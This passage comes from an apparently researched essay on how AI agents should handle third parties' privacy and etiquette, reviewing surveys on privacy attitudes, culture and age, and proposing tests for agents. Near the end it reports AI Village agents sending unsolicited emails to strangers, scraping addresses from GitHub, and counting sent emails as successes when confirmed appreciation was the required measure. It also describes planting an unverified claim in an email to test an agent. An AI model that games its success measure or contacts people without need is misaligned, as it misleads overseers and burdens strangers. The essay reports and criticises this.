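| A named illness, a vague excuse and a restaurant closure | −2, 0, +2 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 20% |

Guo and colleagues' scenarios resemble the upper row. Martin and Nissenbaum varied the features that should matter according to contextual integrity, which pushes a study towards the lower row. Neither share applies to everything an agent does, which ranges from handling restaurant closures to chemotherapy. The situation probably explains more of the variation in expectations across all of that work, but the person probably explains more within the sensitive part, which causes most of the trouble.

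Woodruff and colleagues built a statistical model of the ratings from participants' attitudes, personality, demographics and views of each situation, and it explained 59% of the variance. The general attitude scales had only small effects that didn't seem robust. The strongest predictor was how risky the participant thought the particular disclosure would be. Each step up in perceived risk lowered the likelihood of disclosing by 0.33 points on the five-point scale, so two people three steps apart on risk would differ by about a point. Perceived advantage also mattered, at 0.15 points a step.

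Perceived risk is one person's view of one disclosure, so it is higher both for careful people and in dangerous situations. Participants rated the risk in the same sitting as they made their decisions, so they may have adjusted one answer to justify the other. Still, the result suggests that "Would it be a problem if your colleagues heard about this?" is a much more useful question for Sam than "Do you care about privacy?"

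### What an agent may infer

A user's general privacy type justifies very little of what her agent does. If Dana scores high on need for privacy, her agent has some reason to leave her name or identifying details out of messages about her when it is unsure. If she looks unconcerned on Westin's questions, the agent has learned that she trusts companies and the law, but almost nothing about what she wants her friends to know. Either way, the agent has learned nothing about Sam, who never filled in the questionnaire. A developer who offers a "privacy level" setting should therefore apply it only to information about the user.

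An agent can justifiably infer more from the situation than from the kind of person involved. It can infer that nobody minds hearing about a restaurant closure, that illness is sensitive in most settings, that telling a colleague differs from telling a friend, and often who has the right to decide. It can also recognize when expectations are unsettled because the practice is new or the people involved had no real choice about accepting it.

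An agent can't tell from the situation or the kind of person exactly what a particular person would accept in a sensitive message. Among people who agree that Sam's illness is private, some would accept "a friend needs me" and some wouldn't. To find out, the agent needs something from the person concerned, such as an earlier decision about a similar message or an answer to a question.

The earlier test with two inboxes catches an agent that treats Dana's permission as covering Sam. A tester can check whether a privacy type has the same effect by adding a note that Dana is "not bothered about privacy" and counting how often Sam's illness then appears in messages to other people. To check for the opposite mistake, the tester can add an email in which Sam writes that everyone at the dinner may know about the treatment. If the agent still refuses to mention it when Dana asks it to explain, it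 is applying the general norm about illness even though Sam, the person it protects, has given permission.

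## Correcting for country and culture

An agent can often guess which country a person lives in from an address, a phone number or a time zone. Most of the surveys described so far questioned Americans, so a developer might hope to adjust their answers for where Dana, Sam and the dinner group come from. This would help if countries differed enough to change what one person is likely to accept, and if the agent knew the size and direction of the difference.

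### What 90 societies share

The broadest evidence on everyday conduct comes from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paired 15 behaviours, such as eating, flirting, crying and using a mobile phone, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a job interview and a bus ride. Each participant rated some of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate, which the researchers recoded to run from −2.5 to +2.5. For each combination, they used the average rating from about 54 people in a society as that society's norm.

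People in different societies rank combinations of behavior and situation in much the same order of appropriateness. According to Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), norms varied more between situations than between cultures. For example, listening to music on headphones is considered appropriate on the street and inappropriate at a funeral all over the world.

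Participants in different societies also agreed on why someone might object to a behavior. Kissing in a job interview struck people as vulgar, for example, and laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate. The share of people calling each combination of behavior and situation vulgar had a correlation of 0.96 between societies with more and less individualistic values. The correlation was 0.92 for "inconsiderate" and 0.88 for "lacks sense".

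Eriksson and colleagues call the remaining variation between societies "relatively small", but it follows a pattern. They scored each society on whether its members put the care and liberty of individuals above loyalty, authority and purity, using dilemmas such as whether to cause someone pain or be disloyal to one's kin. Scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each extra point was associated with ratings 0.28 points higher overall. The gap between Ethiopia and Sweden therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 points on a scale that spans five points.

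Higher-scoring societies were especially permissive about vulgar behaviour but less permissive about behaviour that bothers other people in a particular situation. This complicates an older theory that places countries on a single scale. Michele Gelfand and co-workers (2011) compared 33 nations and distinguished "tight" cultures, which have strong norms and little tolerance for breaking them, from "loose" ones, which have weaker norms and more tolerance. An agent that treated a whole country as strict would be too permissive about some behaviours and too strict about others.

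Such labels also go out of date. The Global Study reused situations and behaviours from Gelfand's survey, which ran from 2000 to 2003, so the researchers could measure change in 22 societies. Crying became more acceptable in all of them, by 0.56 points on average, and listening to headphones became more acceptable in nearly all, by 0.48 points. Flirting became less acceptable by 0.34 points and arguing by 0.31. Most societies have loosened overall, though they still differ in tightness, as the John Templeton Foundation's *We're Getting More Tolerant* notes.

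The samples were not nationally representative. At least 55% of participants were students, and the average age was 27. Still, the societies' average values correlated fairly well with those from representative surveys (0.85 for belief in God and 0.73 for attitudes to matters such as divorce). The larger limitation for an agent is that none of the 150 combinations involves passing on someone's news, so the Global Study is much more relevant to manners than to sharing news of Sam's chemotherapy.

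### How much a country reveals about privacy

Cross-national privacy surveys are mostly about organisations collecting data. In *Cross-Cultural Privacy Prediction*, Li, Kobsa and colleagues (2017) surveyed 9,625 adults in Australia, Canada, China, Germany, India, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person rated six of 192 scenarios as acceptable or unacceptable. In one scenario, a company with no locations in the participant's country collected the participant's location and contact list from a phone.

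The researchers then trained a program to predict these answers, first without cultural information and then with it. They tried using the participant's country and Geert Hofstede's scores, which rate national cultures on dimensions such as individualism and the avoidance of uncertainty.

| What the program knew | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The person's demographics | 74.5% |
| Demographics, privacy attitudes and the scenario | 76.2% |
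| All of these and the country | 76.4% |
| All of these and Hofstede's scores for the country | 76.8% |

Adding the country produced about two more correct predictions per thousand, and adding Hofstede's scores about six. The accuracy in the top row, and the other measure Li and colleagues report for it, match what a program would get by always giving the more common answer. Using everything they knew about a person, a scenario and a country together therefore improved accuracy over that rule by only about two points.

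Li and colleagues read the result more favourably, concluding that culture improves predictions. They found that a person's country was almost as useful for predicting their answer as the best single predictor, which combined the type of data with how the company collected it. Both readings are fair, because even the best predictor was weak. By the paper's measure, knowing the country removed roughly 5% of the uncertainty about whether someone would accept a scenario.

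Earlier surveys disagree on whether people in individualistic countries are more or less concerned about privacy. Li and colleagues cite Milberg and co-workers, who found more concern, and Bellman and co-workers, who found less. This may be partly because countries differ in more than culture. *International Differences in Information Privacy Concerns* (Bellman, Johnson and colleagues, 2004), a global survey of consumers, found that concern declined with internet experience, and that differences in regulation accounted for the link between cultural values and concern. But new cultural differences appeared when the researchers allowed for regulation.

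Neubaum, Metzger and colleagues (2023) make a similar case in *How Subjective Norms Relate to Personal Privacy Regulation in Social Media*, using a survey of 1,060 Facebook users in the United States and Germany. They argue that cultural values do not consistently explain why people in different countries manage privacy differently. They suggest looking instead at the rules people believe apply to their own information and to information they share with others, which a country's approach to regulation helps to shape. If they are right, an agent would do better to find out which rules a person has lived under than how individualistic the person's country is.

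People with similar attitudes also live in different countries. Rho, Kobsa and Nguyen (2018), in *Differences in Online Privacy and Security Attitudes Based on Economic Living Standards*, sorted 24,143 people in 24 countries into three profiles based on their answers to 83 questions, so some countries must share a profile.

### Why an average says little about one person

A real difference between two countries can be nearly useless for predicting individuals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in country A rate a message about a friend's illness 0.5 points higher on average than people in country B, and that ratings in each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.4. If you pick one person at random from each country, the one from the stricter country will be more permissive about 40% of the time.

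A survey with thousands of participants would easily detect the half-point gap, and a company could use that gap when deciding how to word a notice for everyone in country B. But Dana's agent is writing about one person. If it assumed Sam was stricter than Dana because of where they come from, it would be wrong in two cases out of five.

The same warning applies to Hofstede's scores, which come from comparing country averages. Li and colleagues note that the scores are not meant to describe an individual's psychology. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of treating a group's average as a fact about its members.

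### Whether a model can supply the correction

An agent needs no survey table if its language model can already predict how norms differ between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this against the Global Study in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They prompted four models to estimate the average rating that people in each of the 90 societies would give each of the 150 combinations. They then checked whether the estimates matched the survey in how far apart the societies were and how they ranked.

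| Model | Size of the differences, compared with the survey | Average correlation with the survey's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

If the survey put two societies a full point apart, a model would typically put them less than half a point apart. It would also often put them in the wrong order. If ratings have a roughly bell-shaped spread, a correlation between 0.23 and 0.33 means that a model would correctly identify the stricter of two societies about 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Random error in the survey explains only a little of these errors in ordering, since correcting for it raised the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

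The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar, which would give models more to learn from. Few people write down what their neighbours think of a message that explains too much. If Eriksson and colleagues are right, an agent may know least about the norms Dana needs it to follow, though nobody tested the models on messages.

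Writing the prompts in the local language helped modestly. In a test with 16 societies and 30 combinations, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in the size of the differences. But when the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four languages, the added differences matched the survey better in two models and no better in the other two. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

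The researchers also left out the country, as most users do. Three of the four models then gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. The ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies, depending on the model. An agent with no instructions about country thus applies something like its model's idea of American expectations.

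The survey's student samples limit the test, but even when the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students in particular, its correlation with the students' ratings was only 0.30. They also ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, and companies have released stronger models since, so the exact figures may not hold for a current agent. Models did much better in an earlier study of a single country, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, in which they estimated American everyday norms more accurately than most of the human participants did. A developer who tested an agent only on American norms could easily overestimate how well it understands norms elsewhere.

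Shao and colleagues filled the privacy benchmark *PrivacyLens* with norms of everyday communication in the United States, so an agent that passes has shown it can respect norms Americans recognise.

### Custom against personal preference

An agent could know all of a country's customs and still not know how closely people there expect one another to follow them. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, built a set of scenarios called PACT in which a custom conflicts with a personal preference. In one, an Indian dining custom requires guests to wait for the host, but the guest would rather eat while the food is hot. A model must choose whether to follow the custom or allow the preference.

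The models differed sharply. Mistral followed the custom almost every time, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it, while Llama and GPT-5.4-mini often allowed them to. Most of the models were small, so this is weak evidence about any particular agent on sale. But the results show that a developer's choice of model can determine whether an agent follows custom or preference, perhaps without the developer noticing.

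Borah and colleagues also collected 4,098 judgments on 63 scenarios from 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. The country where a scenario took place was the best predictor of whether people chose the custom, ahead of the participant's own country. The gap between the two answers was modest but varied by country. Participants in Brazil and India gave preferences more weight in their own choices than in their judgments of what was appropriate, while those in the United States and South Africa did the reverse.

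Agreement was lowest when people judged scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues measured agreement as the share of a group that chose the more common option, so a group split 70 to 30 scores 0.70. They relate the result to research showing that people see more variety within their own group than in others, and picture unfamiliar cultures more simply. The measure runs high in small groups. Three people choosing by coin toss would score 0.75 on average. If fewer people judged each foreign scenario than each domestic one, part of the difference would come from group size.

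If the result holds, agreement among outsiders is a poor check on a cultural correction. Suppose a developer in California asks colleagues how people in India feel about sharing news of an illness, and they all give the same answer. They may agree because they know little about India, and a group of Indians might well disagree with one another. The models were no better at spotting contested cases. Borah and colleagues checked whether a model's answers varied more on the scenarios that divided people, and the best correlation was 0.24. Telling a model to answer as someone of the participant's country, age and gender didn't reliably bring its answers closer to what people chose.

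### Three countries in one message

Suppose Dana grew up in the United States, Sam in Ethiopia and Sam's co-worker in Brazil, and all three now live in Stockholm. Dana's agent again has to tell the dinner group about the new date, and it has some reason to follow the norms of each of the four countries.

| Country | Reason to follow its norms | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Dana, the user) | The message goes out in Dana's name, and her friends will judge her by it | Dana's customs can't settle what others may learn about Sam |
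| Ethiopia (Sam, the subject) | Sam has most to lose if the news spreads | The agent would be guessing Sam's wishes from a birthplace |
| Brazil (the co-worker, a recipient) | Recipients decide whether a message seems cold or intrusive | Other members of the group may come from elsewhere |
| Sweden (where they all live) | Everyone there has had to learn the local customs | People may keep older expectations about illness after they move |

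PACT treats the receiver's country as the local context. That suits its scenarios, many of which involve a guest and a host, because whether a guest takes off their shoes mainly affects the host. In Dana's case, Sam is the person most affected but neither sends nor receives the message, so a rule based only on the sender and receiver leaves Sam out.

The agent can consider what the message reveals separately from how it reads. Sam's expectations matter most in deciding what to reveal, and the agent has better evidence of them than Sam's nationality. The email shows that Sam told Dana about the chemotherapy in order to have company at the hospital. The recipients' customs deserve more weight in deciding how the message should read. The agent might consider whether people in this group expect a greeting or would find a bare date rude. If it thinks they would, it can add warmth without adding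 facts, for instance by writing that Dana is sorry to move the dinner and is looking forward to seeing everyone.

For many cross-border messages, the agent doesn't have to choose which country's expectations to follow. The group's members probably all expect to hear the new date, wherever they grew up. When expectations differ and Sam has left no evidence of which to follow, no survey of countries can determine whose should prevail, so the agent needs a default like those compared later.

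### What stereotyping would look like

The agent in this example might notice that Sam comes from Ethiopia and recall that Ethiopia had the lowest score for individualistic morality in the Global Study. It could conclude that illness is a matter for the whole community and give the group the full reason. It could equally conclude that Sam would feel ashamed, and so refuse to mention the treatment even to someone Sam had asked Dana to tell. The score supports neither conclusion, because it comes from dilemmas about harm, loyalty and authority, not about who should hear of an illness.

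A model may act on such assumptions without stating them. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the plots of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States and asked it to list the social norms in each. People from those countries rated its norms about as accurate as ones written by people, but more generic and less stereotypical. When the model was asked instead whether people from a given country would agree with a norm, its answers were stereotypical. An agent makes the second kind of judgment whenever it predicts what Sam would accept, so a developer can't rule out stereotyping by checking that the agent avoids offensive generalisations.

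The PACT results suggest another form it could take. On average, the models' choices leaned towards personal preference in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and towards custom in South Asian, East Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Borah and colleagues warn against reading this as a fact about those countries. An agent with the same leaning might make an exception to the usual rule about illness for a British friend but apply the rule to an Indian friend.

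A tester can check for this by changing only the clues to Sam's origin, such as the surname or the phone number's country code. Models' answers vary from run to run, so the tester should run each version many times and count how often the draft mentions the illness. If the rate changes with the surname, the agent is drawing conclusions about Sam's privacy from ancestry. The tester can also vary the surname in the earlier test where Sam gives permission, and the agent should act on the permission equally often for every surname.

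These tests won't catch an agent that never adjusts to a country, because it will give the same American answer to every version. To catch one, the tester needs situations with a well-documented local custom. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 of them for 75 countries in *The Culture Within*. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands over a wrapped birthday present, which the host by custom sets aside to open later. The researchers asked three openly available models for advice and checked whether it matched the custom.

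| What the prompt contained | Advice that matched the custom |
|---|---|
| The situation only | 40% to 52% |
| The situation and the country | 58% to 75% |
| The situation, the country and the true custom | 93% to 96% |
| The situation, the country and a false custom | 16% to 43% |

When no country was named, the models' advice matched the customs of English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country narrowed the gap to between 7 and 9 points. The models scored higher when they chose between two answers than when they wrote their own, so multiple-choice tests overstate how well an agent will do when it has to write messages. The customs came from published country profiles, which Arif and colleagues treat as common preferences that vary within each country. A 96% match for Indonesia therefore means that the advice agreed with the profile,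 not with every Indonesian.

The last two rows matter most for an agent that reads its user's mail. Giving the models a checked description of a custom worked much better than relying on their memory, so a developer who wants an agent to respect gift-giving customs should let it look them up. But the models accepted a false description almost as readily as a true one, even when they had answered correctly given only the country. Training on examples with false customs raised the share of matching answers to between 85% and 93% when the prompt contained a false custom.

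Dana's inbox is full of claims that nobody has checked. If a member of the dinner group once wrote to her that "where Sam comes from, everybody shares this kind of news", an agent that treats emails as reliable might take this as permission to mention Sam's illness, even though the claim didn't come from Sam. A tester can plant that sentence in an old email and see whether the illness then appears in the agent's draft.

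## Why a user's age is a weak guide

Age is a weak guide to a user's privacy expectations, but developers might rely on it because it is easy to get. Many services ask for a date of birth at sign-up, so an agent may know its user's exact age while it can only guess at her customs. A developer might assume that a 23-year-old grew up sharing her life online and won't mind if her agent explains her absences freely, but that a 68-year-old would want it to be discreet.

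### From digital natives to people who don't mind

This reasoning owes much to the phrase "digital native". Prensky (2001), in *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants*, used it for students who had grown up with computers, video games and mobile phones. He called older people "digital immigrants", who could learn the new ways but would always keep an "accent", such as printing out an email to read it. Prensky claimed that the natives thought differently and that schools should teach them faster and with more games, but he did not mention privacy.

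Harvard Magazine's *Born Digital* describes digital natives as going online to reveal themselves, in ways that baffle people with other attitudes to privacy. In 2010 Mark Zuckerberg argued that social norms had moved towards sharing more, with more people. *No, digital natives are not clueless about protecting their privacy online* (Blank, 2014) points out that he had an obvious commercial interest in that being true.

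Bennett, Maton and Kervin (2008), in *The ‘digital natives’ debate*, reviewed the research and found little evidence that people who grew up with digital technology are uniformly skilled with it. In one survey of 4,374 students at 13 US institutions, nearly all used email, but only about 21% made their own content for the web. Bennett and colleagues suggest that there may be as much variation within the generation as between generations. If so, a user's birth date would reveal little about her skills, and there is even less reason to expect it to reveal what she would let an agent say.

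### What young adults wanted and what they knew

*How Different are Young Adults from Older Adults* (Hoofnagle, King and colleagues, 2010) compares, by age, the answers from telephone interviews with 1,000 American adults who used the internet or email. The interviews took place in the summer of 2009.

| Share of people who | Ages 18–24 | Ages 65 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had refused to give a business information | 82% | 85% | 88% |
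| Wanted others to ask before posting a recognisable photo of them | 84% | 88% | 86% |
| Wanted a law giving them the right to know what a website knows about them | 62% | 69% | 68% |
| Wanted a law making websites delete stored information | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Would fine a company over $2,500 for illegal use of someone's information | 54% | 77% | 69% |
| Got none of five questions about online privacy law right | 42% | 31% | 30% |
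| Got none of four questions about offline privacy law right | 50% | 27% | 27% |

The survey included only about 140 people aged 18 to 24 and 86 aged 65 or over, so chance could easily produce a ten-point gap between those two columns. The first four rows therefore give no good reason to treat the youngest and oldest adults differently. The youngest adults were more lenient about fines, though over half still chose the highest amount offered.

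The knowledge questions were true-or-false statements, all of them false, such as the claim that a website with a privacy policy can't share your information without your permission. People aged 18 to 24 got an average of 1.12 of the five online statements right, and everyone else got 1.61. Random guessing would average 2.5, so most people of every age overestimated their protection or didn't know. The evidence for an age gap is stronger for the offline statements, where the youngest group differed significantly from each of the others. Online, people aged 55 to 64 did almost as badly as the youngest group, with 39% getting nothing right.

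Hoofnagle and colleagues suggest that young people share freely partly because they think the law protects them, not because they don't care about privacy. This explanation is a serious alternative to assuming that young users are indifferent, though comparing age groups can't prove it. As with Westin's pragmatists, someone who seems untroubled may not know the terms on which their data is shared.

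The survey dates from 2009, and its youngest participants are now between 35 and 41. It also left out people who were offline, including many of the oldest, and the older people who were online may not have been typical of their age group.

### Sharing more, with fewer people

Even if young people do post more, their behaviour can differ from what they think is acceptable. In *Facebook Privacy Settings*, boyd and Hargittai surveyed 1,115 first-year students in Chicago in 2009, nearly all aged 18 or 19, and 495 of them answered again in 2010. Among Facebook users who answered both times, the share who had never changed their privacy settings fell from 9% to 2%, and the share who had changed them at least four times rose from 24% to 51%.

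The question covered any changes a student had ever made, so the count could only rise over time. Facebook had also changed its privacy settings repeatedly, and in December 2009 it prompted users to review them, with "Everyone" already selected for many kinds of post. Still, students who cared nothing for privacy would probably not have kept going back. Similarly, a Pew survey that boyd and Hargittai cite found that 71% of social network users aged 18 to 29 had changed their settings, compared with 62% of those aged 30 to 49 and 55% of those aged 50 to 64. Users can change a setting to make a profile more open or more private, so these figures show attention to privacy rather than strictness.

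Young people often worried about a different audience. Raynes-Goldie's *Aliases, creeping, and wall cleaning* (2010), a year-long study of Facebook users in Toronto, found that younger users cared more about "social privacy", meaning what people they know can find out, than about what institutions collect. Some of the ways they protected it violated other people's privacy. The teenagers boyd had interviewed earlier worried most about people with direct power over them, such as parents, teachers and college admissions officers. Marwick and boyd's interviews fit this pattern, including the one with the girl who used a song lyric to hide her sadness from her mother.

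Suppose Dana is 23 and has told 600 followers about a break-up from an account her mother can't see. An agent that counts her posts will class her as open. If it then explains to her mother why Dana is missing Sunday lunch, it will reveal the break-up to the person she was hiding it from. Most of the questions in Hoofnagle and colleagues' survey were about companies and websites, so even a perfect version of it would not detect this mistake. The earlier test of changing only the recipient would detect it if one of the recipients were a parent.

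### Heavy users who distrust AI

Attitudes to AI offer a recent test of whether people who use a technology accept what it does with information. In February 2026, 66% of US adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 or over (Pew Research Center, *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, 2026). Yet in the same survey, young adults were also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally (McClain, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, 2026). By August their concern was rising, which Park links to jobs in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

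A developer shouldn't reverse the stereotype and assume that young users are more private, because somebody who fears that AI will take her job may not mind an agent mentioning her migraine. Nor can a developer assume that older people avoid chatbots to protect their privacy. Among all adults who didn't use chatbots, 54% gave worry about their personal information as a major reason, but 60% gave lack of interest. Pew's published figures for these reasons don't separate the age groups.

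### Age, generation and period

When young and old people do answer differently, a single survey can't show why. People may change as they grow older (an age effect), people born around the same time may keep a difference for life (a generation effect), or events may change everybody at about the same time (a period effect).

Hoofnagle and colleagues found what looks like an age effect in whether people check their credit reports. Among those aged 18 to 24, 48% never checked theirs, compared with 14% of those aged 25 to 34. They attribute the gap to credit reports starting to matter when people buy homes and hold credit cards without a parent's signature. ChatGPT use shows a clear period effect, since nobody could use it before late 2022. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), use rose between 2023 and 2025 from 33% to 58% among adults under 30, from 21% to 41% among those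 aged 30 to 49, and from 4% to 10% among those 65 or over. A developer who treated the 2023 figure for those aged 30 to 49 as a trait of their generation would have been badly out of date by 2025.

The effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a survey in 2026 finds that 60% of people in their twenties would let a friend give the full reason for their absence, but only 30% of people in their sixties would. The lower rows give two possible results for the same survey in 2006.

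| Survey | People in their 20s | People in their 40s | People in their 60s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| 2006, if people grow more reserved as they age | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| 2006, if each generation stays more open than the one before | 45% | 30% | 15% |

The middle row shows that young people were just as open twenty years ago. Those same people are now in their forties, and their figure has dropped from 60% to 45%. The 2026 row alone could make today's young people look like a new, more open generation.

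Even both surveys together may not show which explanation is right. The bottom row would look the same if people grew more reserved with age while society as a whole became 15 points more open. A person's year of birth is the survey year minus their age, so a steady generation effect looks exactly like a steady age effect plus a steady period effect. The explanations differ only in their forecasts. If a generation keeps its habits, today's twentysomethings will still be at 60% in 2046, but if openness falls with age and society stops changing, they will be at 45%.

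*Millennials will make online sharing in networks a lifelong habit* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) reported that technology experts generally expected young people to keep sharing as they took on more responsibilities. Two-thirds agreed that this would still be so in 2020, according to NetFamilyNews' *Is the concept of privacy changing?* Their forecast assumed a generation effect. A TeachPrivacy blog post on a study by Hoofnagle and colleagues raised the other possibility, that young people may not think about consequences yet. Bennett and colleagues date the original digital natives to births between about 1980 and 1994, so they are now in their thirties and forties. An agent whose model was trained on fifteen-year-old articles about careless youth could apply them to the wrong people, even if the articles were accurate when published.

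### Calls, replies and formality

Stereotypes about age and manners are as common as those about privacy, but there is much less evidence on them. Young people are said to hate phone calls and answer messages within minutes, while older people are said to expect a proper greeting. Prensky's favourite example of a digital immigrant's "accent" was phoning someone to ask "Did you get my email?", but that was a joke about people he knew. In Hoofnagle and colleagues' survey, the question closest to etiquette is the one about asking before posting a photo. Agreement was lowest among people aged 25 to 34 (81%) and highest among those aged 55 to 64 (91%), but it did not rise steadily with age.

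Other factors often explain these habits better than age does. Someone may phone after an email because the matter is urgent or because an earlier email went missing. A 25-year-old nurse may take ten hours to answer because she is on shift. People also confuse the effects of age with those of generation. A student who never makes calls may make twenty a day in her first job.

An agent can usually learn more from past messages than from someone's age, because they show how the people involved write to each other. If Dana's 74-year-old uncle has texted her jokes for years, a formal letter from her agent would seem odd to him. An ordinary polite message at a reasonable hour will suit most new contacts of any age.

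### What an agent may do with a birth date

Age can at most give the agent a first guess about how a user wants information about herself handled, and that guess should count for little once she has made some choices of her own. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of 23-year-old users let their agent mention their own health to friends, but only 40% of 68-year-olds do. If the agent gives the figure for Dana's age the weight of four decisions, its estimate of the chance that she will agree is (4 × that figure + times she agreed) ÷ (4 + decisions so far).

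| Dana's decisions so far | Estimate if she is 23 | Estimate if she is 68 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| Agreed 1 time out of 6 | 34% | 26% |
| Agreed 4 times out of 20 | 27% | 23% |

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8 after six decisions, and to about 3 after twenty. Real starting figures would probably be closer together. In the 2009 survey, the youngest and oldest people differed by only a few points on most privacy attitudes, and Guo and colleagues found no significant effect of age on which messages people accepted. The starting figure deserves less weight the more widely people of the same age differ.

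An agent can't learn anything about Sam from Dana's age or her privacy type. Young adults' mistakes about the law don't justify a special setting for them either, because many people of every age made the same mistakes. An agent should therefore explain to all its users what it reads and who else can see that information.

A tester can give an agent twenty of Dana's past decisions and run the same request many times with her birth year set to 1958 and many times with it set to 2003, changing nothing else. If the drafts about her differ much between the two years, the agent is still relying on her age even though her past decisions are a better guide.

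### Children and teenagers

With minors, age also matters because the law attaches duties to it, and these apply whatever an agent has learned about a child's preferences. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a service that is aimed at children under 13, or that knows a user is under 13, to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a child can consent to an online service's use of personal data from 16, though member states may lower that age to 13. Younger children need a parent to authorise the consent.

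A parent's consent to the service doesn't settle what the agent may tell the parent. A 15-year-old may mind her mother hearing about a break-up more than she minds the company storing a record of it. But parents have responsibilities that friends don't, and most people would want her parents to know if she wrote that she planned to hurt herself. The developer has to decide in advance what guardians can see and tell the teenager before she confides in the agent. If she finds out afterwards, she may stop using it for the things she needs help with.

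Minors also differ from one another. Guo and colleagues cite work by Livingstone suggesting that younger teenagers enjoy building an elaborate image of themselves online, while older ones prefer to show who their friends are. The Pew and Hoofnagle surveys covered only adults, so they are no basis for a starting guess about either group.

Children can also be third parties, like the nephew whose school wrote to Dana. Her permission doesn't cover him, just as it doesn't cover Sam. His parents would normally decide what her friends may hear about him, and his own wishes should count for more as he gets older.

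## Etiquette when the agent acts towards other people

An agent can keep every secret and still treat people badly. Dana's agent could do this several times during her day at the hospital, because it has more to arrange than the dinner. Each task in the table makes somebody deal with an agent they didn't choose.

| Task for Dana's agent | What the other person may lose |
|---|---|
| Write to strangers who have been through chemotherapy and ask what Sam should bring | Time, and some of their privacy if the agent had to dig for their addresses |
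| Phone the restaurant to move the booking | The attention of whoever answers, who can't put a call aside like an email |
| Decline a cousin's invitation for the 12th | The assurance that Dana knows about the invitation and made the choice |
| Join and record a work meeting that Dana will miss | Candour, since people speak more carefully when there is a recording |
| Answer Sam's email | The sense that a friend read it and cared |
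| Negotiate a refund for a theatre ticket | An opponent who gets tired or embarrassed and gives up |

### A thank-you email to a stranger

On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, to thank him for four decades of work. The agent belonged to AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage in which language models pursue open-ended goals on their own computers. That week's goal was to do random acts of kindness. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from the project's logs. The agent got Pike's address from the record of a code change on GitHub. It spent about six minutes filling in and sending the email, then started looking for its next recipient.

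Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Much of his post attacked the AI industry's spending and its effect on the planet, so it is poor evidence of how someone who likes AI would react to the email. But other people objected too. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, replied "Stop" to his own thank-you email, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). The developer Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell all the others that spamming people is not a kindness.

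The project's staff had told the agents that an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents instead checked that each email had reached the "sent" folder. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts and received one confirmed warm reply, from a woman who runs a chair-caning business. A language model wrote the summary that gives these figures, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes. The agents had no grounds for treating silence as thanks, although silence doesn't prove that a recipient was annoyed.

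On 26 December, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails, and about half an hour later he barred them from submitting or commenting on code on GitHub. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, and he was probably right. If each of 157 people spent a minute on one, they lost under three hours in total. The harm to Pike was mostly that he received a message written as personal gratitude when no person had felt any. Willison argues that thank-you notes from AI systems can't feel meaningful, and that only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time.

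Binksmith also conceded that the project should have acted sooner. A few weeks earlier, its agents had sent about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists, and most of the emails contained errors. The agents had invented most of the addresses, which limited the damage.

AI Village now requires its agents to get a human's approval before contacting anyone for the first time. The agent submits the recipient and the text, and the human approves the message only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Staff introduced the check because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents may still answer people who wrote to them first. Dana's agent could use the same test before writing to strangers about chemotherapy. A nurse who runs an advice line would expect the question, but someone who once mentioned a tumour on a forum would not.

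### Calls, invitations, meetings and condolences

None of the agents in AI Village phoned Pike or recorded him, so the advice for Dana's other tasks is based on who bears the burden rather than on measured reactions.

Restaurant staff expect calls about bookings, so Dana's agent may phone to book a table. It should say in its first sentence that it is an AI assistant calling for Dana, and have her number ready in case the staff would rather talk to her. It shouldn't phone twelve restaurants to compare tables, because each might hold a table for her and she would use only one.

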